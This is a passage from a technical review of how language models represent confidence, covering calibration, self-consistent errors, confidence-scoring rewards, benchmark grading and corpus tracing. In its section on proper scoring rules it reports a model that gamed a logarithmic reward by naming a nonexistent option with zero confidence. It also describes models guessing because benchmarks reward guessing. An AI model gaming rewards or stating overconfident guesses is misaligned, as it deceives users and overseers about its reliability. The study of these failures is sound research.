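| Darwin's birthplace | 6 Shrewsbury, 3 Cambridge, 1 London | 0.6 | 1.30 bits | Partly |
| The capital of France | 10 Paris | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Share of the brain that people use | 10 "10%" | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| A point of the compass | 3 north, 3 south, 2 east, 2 west | 0.3 | 1.97 bits | No |
| Direction of the chapel door | 3 north, 3 south, 2 east, 2 west | 0.3 | 1.97 bits | Yes |

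### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues explain that base models are well calibrated because training should find easy ways to reduce the loss. For calibration over the meanings of answers, the loss can be reduced by shifting probability towards or away from the most common answer, but a network can do this only one token at a time.

Suppose a model gives too much probability to answers that mean Paris. These answers can begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token before it has named any city. It can do this correctly only if it can already estimate how likely its answer is to mean Paris, which requires knowing how its own answers will be distributed but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available at every token, the correction is a simple reweighting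 of the next-token probabilities.

In a test on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, researchers trained a small add-on to each model to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. When the add-on did this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

The theory also explains why models that reason step by step are poorly calibrated, since the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning starts. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it appeared in too few of the samples.

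For base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A model that has learned little can therefore be as well calibrated as one that has learned a lot, provided its answers vary enough. Kissling and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, but they based their scores on the probabilities of fixed sentences, not on sampled meanings.

### The same wrong answer every time

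Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same wrong meaning as the model's main answer. They measured how well different scores separated errors from right answers, using two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC ranges.

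| Score | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to do worse on these errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. P(True) and the probes also did worse, which is more informative because they do not depend on variation between samples.

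In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors remained about as common or increased slightly. Comparing samples therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The number of self-consistent errors depends partly on the sampling temperature. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.8 to 0.94. The chance that 15 samples all give that answer is then 40%, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1. Even at a temperature of 1, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 5%, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it.

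A second model helps because different models tend to make different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error consistently only 9.6% of the time. Both models would probably have learned falsehoods that are common on the web, so the low overlap suggests that most of these errors have another source. But the second model was five times as large, and Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes the errors.

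Ten identical answers can result from very different training data. A model may have learned a claim about brains from thousands of pages, or the direction a chapel door faces from a single page that was wrong. It may also have seen no page that contains the answer, and produce the same wrong answer each time by applying a faulty rule it learned.

### Several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty*, by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), examines the opposite failure. They compare a model's probabilities over meanings, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*, and split the cross-entropy between them:

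cross-entropy of p* and p = entropy of p* + divergence of p from p*

The entropy of p* is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the epistemic part. Epistemic uncertainty here means the model's distance from the truth, not disagreement between models.

If only one answer is right, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. High entropy is then a reliable sign of ignorance. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the right one has at most 0.25, so the divergence is at least 2 bits. Low entropy makes ignorance unlikely but does not rule it out, because the model may be confident and wrong.

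When a question has several right answers, high entropy doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge. If a model gives each direction a probability of 0.25, its divergence from the correct distribution is zero on the compass question, where all four directions are equally correct, and 2 bits on the chapel question, where only one is. Tomov and colleagues prove that such a pair of cases exists for any set of probabilities, so no formula that uses only the model's probabilities can tell them apart.

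For their experiments, they estimated true distributions from English Wikipedia. For example, a model asked for one component of the fire triangle can correctly name heat, fuel or oxygen. They counted 31, 32 and 25 mentions of these facts, so they set the true probabilities to 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with one answer. The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by the model's divergence, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover base and assistant versions of three models.

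| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small neural network reading activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores even indicated higher confidence when the model was more wrong. For example, a model that always answers "north" when asked to name a point of the compass has zero entropy, but its distribution is far from the true one.

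This test sets a strict standard for knowledge, since a model that nearly always names oxygen would count as ignorant even if it could list all three components when asked. The true distributions also contain only proportions, so counts of 3,100, 3,200 and 2,500 would have given the same result as 31, 32 and 25. The experiment shows that the scores fail to measure ignorance when several answers are right, but it does not test whether they measure how much evidence supports an answer.

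Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use a simpler standard that accepts any valid answer. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer, and the second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third lacks a necessary detail, such as which building the question is about, so the right response is to ask for it. They tested about twenty scores on three assistants with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each score, they withheld the answers with the least certain scores and measured how much the quality of the rest improved.

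The best score depended on the type of question. For questions with one right answer, the best scores combined token probabilities with agreement between samples. For questions with several right answers, scores based on token probabilities alone could do better, because agreement-based confidence scores fall when samples give different right answers. For questions with missing details, the confidence that the model stated in words did well, especially in the larger models. All the scores tracked answer quality best when each question had one right answer.

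The assistants almost never asked for the missing detail. They picked one interpretation and answered, so nearly all their responses to the incomplete questions counted as wrong. A confidence score could therefore do well in that test mainly by recognising incomplete questions, without measuring how much the model had learned about the subjects of the questions.

### Long scientific answers

The studies above mostly used short answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested four scores on 685,000 longer responses from 12 assistants and reasoning models. The questions went from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, and average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. The models gave ten responses to each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, they judged each option separately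 as correct or incorrect.

Of the four scores, only agreement between the ten responses was well calibrated. Stated confidence was high almost regardless of accuracy, although one family of reasoning models was somewhat better calibrated on hard questions. Many models gave P(True) scores close to 1 for nearly everything. The remaining score multiplies together the confidence for each token, so it was close to zero for almost any long answer.

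Temperature scaling cannot repair scores that have collapsed in this way. If a model gives 0.99 to every answer and is right 70% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the 0.99 to 0.70, but right and wrong answers will still have the same score. Müller and colleagues also warn that calibration error can hide the problem, because it is zero if the constant score equals the model's accuracy.

Müller and colleagues' result for agreement seems to conflict with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that post-training and step-by-step reasoning often spoil this kind of calibration. The measure may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues' main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 as confidence rose from 0.2 to 0.8. They also inspected plots of confidence against accuracy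 and judged the two well aligned, so the different questions and models may also explain part of the conflict. Anyone who relies on agreement should still check its calibration on their own questions.

### Answering, abstaining and searching

Despite these failures, a calibrated score is useful for deciding what to do with an answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −4, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − 4 × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The best choice between answering and abstaining therefore depends only on p, regardless of whether one document or fifty support the answer.

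Searching is a third option. If a search deducts 0.3 points and always finds the right answer, it scores 0.7 points. The decision again depends only on p. Answering directly is better if p is above 0.94, and searching is better otherwise.

A score's ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones matters as much as its calibration here. A model that gives every answer 0.7 would search every time under these rules, even for facts it has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing the questions with the highest semantic entropy improved accuracy on the remaining questions more than using the other scores they tested. Generating ten samples to measure semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

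The rules also treat low confidence as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. On the compass question, the largest share is 0.3, so a system that follows them would search for something the model has already learned. Goloburda and colleagues recommend that a system abstain or search when knowledge is missing, offer several answers when several are right, and ask the user when the question is unclear. A single score is not enough to choose among these responses, because it can be the same in all three cases.

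The amount of evidence behind an answer matters when a search finds only one more report, which may be wrong. That report is more likely to change an answer based on a single source than one based on many, but a reader can't tell from a calibrated score of 0.9 which kind of answer it is.

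## How fine-tuning and grading change the confidence a model states

Further training can change both a model's token probabilities and the confidence it states. Post-training can damage a base model's calibration because it often rewards right answers regardless of the model's confidence. Newer rewards also score the stated confidence, which can make it much more accurate, but they train the model to predict whether its answer is right rather than how much training data supports it.

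### What a reward for right answers does to confidence

The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints two histograms comparing the probabilities the model gave to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The probabilities matched the actual accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and clearly less well afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in open models.

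Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, a model that chooses A with probability q earns an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. A model that maximises this reward therefore gives A a probability of 1, even though A is right only 70% of the time. Some training methods limit this effect by penalising a model for moving far from its starting probabilities.

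Fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and had them state a probability of being right with each answer. One version was rewarded only for right answers in the required format. With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, which is chance level. Its calibration error was 0.211, equal to its share of wrong answers, so it must have stated almost 100% nearly every time. The reward did not depend on the stated probability, so nothing in training kept it accurate.

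The starting model was already overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.208, so this does not exactly replicate the GPT-4 result. Calibration worsened more clearly on graduate-level science questions, a subject the training did not cover, where the smaller model's calibration error rose from 0.419 to 0.609.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, even a random guess at a birthday, which is right one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

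They propose a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would set the threshold at two thirds.)

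Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model abstains on those 40 and scores 60 with or without a penalty. The second guesses, and on average gets 4 right and 36 wrong. It scores 64 without a penalty and −44 if each wrong answer loses 3 points.

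Stating the threshold lets the same model answer freely at 0.5 and cautiously at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and one can test it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. They also want the main benchmarks to include the penalties, because a separate hallucination test does little if every prominent ranking still rewards guessing.

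The arithmetic is certain, but it is harder to show that grading is why models still make things up. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both rules and compare them. The experiment by Finlay and colleagues is some evidence for the general idea, since rewarding only correctness made stated confidence useless, but their models had to answer every question.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

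A reward can also score the confidence itself. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses only 0.36. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, then

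expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The first term rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other proper scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. Suppose the reward is c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model stated for what happened. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success and a stated confidence of 30% has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Honest attempts do better only when their chance of success is above about 65%.

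Damani and colleagues observed this failure in a toy task where the model predicted which of several numbered options would come next. The model trained with the logarithmic reward learned to name a nonexistent option with zero confidence in almost every case, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. The model trained with the squared-error reward had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 0.02.

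*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the squared error never exceeding 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit. But a limit alone is not enough, because the weight of the penalty also matters. If the squared error counted double, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, and deliberate errors would again earn a higher reward.

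Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model states how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this number with how often its attempts at that problem succeed. After answering, it states how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this second number with whether the answer was right. Both comparisons use squared error, and a separate reward for right answers keeps the model from failing on purpose.

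The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model. The CALIBER results use the confidence the model states after its answer. All the training used mathematics problems. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of factual questions.

| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
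| Format only | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.298 | 0.597 | 0.887 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.418 | 0.509 | 0.942 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.144 | 0.808 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.399 |

Both rewards made the stated confidence much more accurate, even on trivia questions unlike the training problems. CALIBER's advantage was larger for the smaller model, with a calibration error of 0.028 on mathematics compared with 0.092 for the older reward. The mathematics results probably look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which stage of each training run to report. They did not do this with the other datasets.

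Accuracy on mathematics was only slightly lower with CALIBER (81.7%) than with the plain reward (83.3%). On the graduate-level science questions, the bigger model got 60% right after training with the plain reward, 58% with CALIBER, and 43% with the older reward.

On SimpleQA, the model answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and its calibration error with CALIBER was still 0.399. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the model's stated confidence averaged about 45%. So confidence trained on mathematics was still far too high on facts the model mostly did not know.

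Self-training can also cause overconfidence. In standard self-training, a model solves problems, software keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those, so it learns mainly from its successes. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added training in which the model evaluates its own solutions. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved both accuracy and calibration over standard self-training, particularly in models with at least 3 billion parameters. A vote among 10 answers, weighted by the model's confidence in each, was as accurate as an unweighted vote among 30 answers from a model trained the standard way.

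### Why these rewards do not teach a document count

The best confidence to state under these rewards is p, whatever p depends on. Suppose one answer comes from a single entry in a reliable register and another from fifty ordinary web pages, and both kinds of answer are right 90% of the time. The model gets the highest average reward by stating 0.9 for both.

A model can still gain from information about document counts when it helps to predict whether an answer is right. For example, half of a model's answers might come from one document each and be right 60% of the time, while the other half come from fifty documents each and are right 90% of the time. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it does best by stating 0.75 for every answer, which gives an average squared error of 0.1875. If its activations contain a trace of the count, it can state 0.6 and 0.9 and reduce the error to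 0.165. Training would then favour using the trace. But the user would see only 0.6 or 0.9, and many other differences between questions could lead to the same two numbers.

Training compares CALIBER's first estimate with the average of many outcomes for one question, so the best report is still a mean, as it is with single-outcome scoring. The outcomes are also the model's own attempts, which can all repeat the same error.

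### What trained confidence tracks

The confidence a model is trained to state may not even match its chance of success very well outside the subjects used in that training. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The training and test questions covered different topics.

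Before training, the models stated their confidence as a number in text, and its average correlation with accuracy was 0.04, or almost none. Yax and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the network's final activations, together with small additions to the network's weights. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this used the probe's output instead of a number in the model's text.

The comparison therefore changes both the training and the method of reading out confidence. Some of the information may already have been in the original network's activations, and training a probe on that unmodified network would show how much the weight changes added. The modified networks could no longer answer questions, so they worked as separate confidence estimators for the original models.

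Yax and colleagues then compared accuracy with output consistency to find out what the trained confidence measured. Consistency is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

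For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the results differed by subject:

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the confidence the model was trained to state was much too high when the model strongly favored a wrong option. This confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, even though the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

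The difference is probably because the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training questions. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

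This suggests that the models learned a general way to gauge how concentrated their own probabilities were, and also learned how well they did on particular kinds of question. Only the general method carried over to new subjects, and it depends on the first-order probabilities, not on the amount of data behind them. The tests covered fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and larger models that reason may do better.

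### Unclear questions and missing knowledge

A model could give more information than a single confidence number by explaining why it is uncertain. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 leading models can do this, using more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. A model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was clear but beyond its abilities.

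For example, "Which way does the door face?" is missing the name of the building, so the right label is "Data Uncertain". If the question names the village chapel and the model does not know the answer, the right label is "Model Uncertain".

Even the best models had trouble telling the two apart, and highly accurate models were not necessarily good at it. The problem may come partly from training, because reinforcement learning on artificial examples made two Qwen models (4 and 8 billion parameters) better at this without lowering their accuracy.

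"Data" in this test means the information in the question, not the training data. A model could label every question correctly without any information about how many documents support its answers. The test also does not measure calibration, since the models reply with a label instead of a probability.

### Can text alone show when a model is making things up?

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, by Tony Mason and Vaastav Anand, uses experiments and mathematics to argue that no training can make the text of an answer a reliable sign of whether the model invented it. The paper recommends also giving users the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

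In the experiment, each of four assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered 200 questions. Half the questions had known answers, and half had none because they asked about things like invented people or future events. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, while the stated confidence of models from the same four families had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36.

These figures may not be comparable. According to the methods description, the 0.757 measures how well entropy separated questions with answers from questions without them, rather than right responses from wrong ones. Mason and Anand give few details of the test of stated confidence and don't make clear whether it used the same 200 questions.

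Entropy has a smaller advantage when the comparison uses the same responses. Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. If a user checked 30% of them and replaced the fabrications with "I don't know", this would rise to 90.2% if the responses to check were chosen by entropy, and to 87.6% if they were chosen by length. Entropy failed on citations, because the models produced invented references with more certainty than real ones. It is also low for a firm "I don't know", so it may become less useful as models learn to decline.

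The first theorem concerns questions such as "What did Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about the decay of mitochondria?" If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it does not, the model should decline. Mason and Anand assume that the response depends only on the question. To be honest in both cases, the model would have to give the right conclusion and decline, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is below 0.5, the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

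The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model is the same whether or not the study exists. If the study exists, the training text may discuss it, and training would then produce different weights. The assumption is reasonable only for a study that left no trace in the training text. In that case, token entropy does not help either, because the model's entropy on a given question is the same whether or not the study exists. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer entropy to the model's output text.

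In the second theorem, a supervisor rewards answers but lacks the resources to check some of them. The supervisor must reward these unchecked answers equally whether they are true or invented, so the model cannot learn the difference from that reward. The theorem is also correct, but a model can learn from questions whose answers the supervisor can check and apply what it learned to other questions. Damani et al. and Finlay et al. train models this way.

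It therefore does not follow that no training can produce honest behaviour. The computer-checked version of the second proof shows only that training makes the same update in both situations, and Mason and Anand argue the rest informally. They also limit their claim to checking answers after deployment, although their summary extends it to every training procedure.

The CALIBER results contradict the broad conclusion. The confidence those models stated separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC above 0.8, even though it is ordinary text. It is still true that someone who sees only one answer and its stated confidence cannot verify that confidence, and has to rely on the model's record on questions with known answers. That record may be a poor guide to obscure facts, as the SimpleQA results show.

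### How often leading models guess

Tests of the strongest models show large differences in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise abstaining. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, when Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version, which models answer in their own words, with one attempt and no tools.

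Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give a right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%.

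A low hallucination rate does not mean a model knows more. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the net score and the hallucination rate together show roughly what share of each model's responses were right and what share were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
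|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis found a rate of only 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have skipped nearly all the questions it could not answer. A year earlier, on the older set of questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in the test, 53%, and a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

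The rate does not measure calibration either. If a perfectly calibrated model answers only when it is 90% confident, and it answers 70 of 100 questions, it gets 63 right and 7 wrong, and its rate is 7 ÷ 37, or 19%. If it learns more and answers 90 questions with the same confidence, it gets 81 right and 9 wrong, and its rate is 9 ÷ 19, or 47%. Its calibration and caution have not changed, but its rate has more than doubled because it has fewer questions left to abstain on. Comparisons are safest between models with similar accuracy.

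Still, the company's overall ranking now gives developers some reason to discourage guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest, answering one more question raises its expected index score only if the answer has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any guess with a chance of being right would raise the expected score.

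A model may give a wrong answer because it is guessing or because it is repeating a falsehood that is common in its training data. The hallucination rate counts both as the same kind of error.

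## Looking up the supporting documents in the training corpus

Someone with access to a model's training corpus can check whether a wrong answer repeats a falsehood from the corpus. They can search the corpus for matching text, estimate which documents influenced the answer, or train the model to name its sources. These methods come closer than a confidence score to measuring how well the training data supports an answer, but they often identify different documents for the same answer.

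### Counting phrases in trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every question would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. A suffix array lists every position in a text, in the alphabetical order of the words from that position to the end. For "to be or not to be", with the words numbered 1 to 6, the order is:

| Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
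| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

All rows that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in this list. "To be" begins the last two rows, so it occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. To find where a phrase's rows start and end, the software checks the middle row, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the boundary, and repeats. With 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps per boundary.

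In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such indexes for open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. An index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length takes under 20 milliseconds on average. The indexes provide the counts that n-gram models stored and neural networks lack, at least for exact strings.

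Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use this kind of index to trace a model's answers to its training data. Their system covers three open OLMo models. The largest was the product of 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens, including its post-training data. The tracing has five steps:

1. Find each stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
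2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These have the lowest product of token frequencies, which favours long stretches with rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard search score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

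The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The system displayed training documents containing the same words, and the user could open the original web page to judge its reliability. But because the system fetches at most ten documents for each matching stretch of text, the display looks much the same for 10 matches as for 10,000.

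### What a match proves

A match proves only that the corpus contains that string. The invented counts below show how a false sentence, "Charles Darwin was born in Cambridge", can consist entirely of common phrases.

| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "Charles Darwin was" | 60,000 |
| "Darwin was born" | 8,000 |
| "was born in" | 20,000,000 |
| "born in Cambridge" | 30,000 |
| "born in Shrewsbury" | 2,000 |
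| "Darwin was born in Cambridge" | 0 |
| "Darwin was born in Shrewsbury" | 700 |

Every three-word phrase in the false sentence occurs thousands of times. Their average count is 5,024,500, compared with 5,017,500 for the true sentence about Shrewsbury, because more people were born in Cambridge. Only a phrase that includes both Darwin and the town distinguishes the true sentence from the false one. OLMoTrace could even highlight the whole false sentence. If "Charles Darwin was born in" and "was born in Cambridge" both passed the filter, the fourth step would merge them, even though no document contains the full sentence.

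A match for the full claim would be better evidence, but the matching document might be quoting the claim to deny it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer or as supporting evidence for it.

Exact search also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code and then searched for the original. Each new name broke a match, leaving short fragments that also appeared in many other files. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its ranking score (the average of 1 divided by the true source's rank) was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's.

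### Do corpus counts predict false answers?

If poorly covered subjects lead to errors, phrase counts should help detect those errors. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using a 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model and an index of its 1.3 trillion training tokens. They trained small decision trees to separate right answers from wrong ones, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. One set of trees used only the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, while the other also used corpus counts and the log-probability of the question.

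| Questions | Log-probability of the answer | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (answers taken from a given passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The gain on TriviaQA is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The gain on NQ-Open looks large, but all results there varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on log-probability scored 64.2%, better than the tree. Counts also helped to catch some NQ-Open errors that had little to do with missing knowledge. One tree isolated 57 false answers, including some where the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer.

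The counts alone were weak predictors of errors. On the two sets of general-knowledge questions, the frequency of a question's phrases had an AUROC of about 0.6, and very frequent answers were often wrong. Long phrases are more specific, but many are missing from the corpus. In NQ-Open, 21% of the questions' four-token sequences and 44% of their five-token sequences never occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him". Zhang and colleagues counted exact phrases, so they did not test whether the number of passages that link a subject to an answer, in any wording, would predict errors better.

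### How influence functions work

Search finds documents that resemble an answer, whether or not they affected the model. An influence function instead estimates how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training.

The calculation uses gradients. A document's gradient lists how fast the loss on that document changes with each of the network's weights. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero. If document z counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the balance is lost and the weights have to move to restore it. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a table of how fast the average gradient changes with each weight. To a first approximation,

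change in weights = −ε × H⁻¹ × gradient of z

fall in the loss on output q = ε × (gradient of q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z)

The influence of z on q is the second expression without the ε. Removing one of N documents corresponds to an ε of −1/N.

A coin gives a model with a single weight, the logit of heads. If a share p of N throws are heads, H is p × (1 − p) and the gradient of each head is p − 1. According to the formula, removing one head raises the loss on heads by

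(1 − p) ÷ (p × N)

For 500 heads in 1,000 throws, the formula gives 0.001, which matches an exact calculation. For 1 head in 2 throws, it gives 0.5, but the true increase is infinite because no heads are left. In this simple model, influence shrinks as evidence accumulates, as do the changes in prediction used to calculate an effective count. But influence also approaches zero as p approaches 1, whatever the value of N. A well-learned fact that no document contradicts would then seem not to depend on any document.

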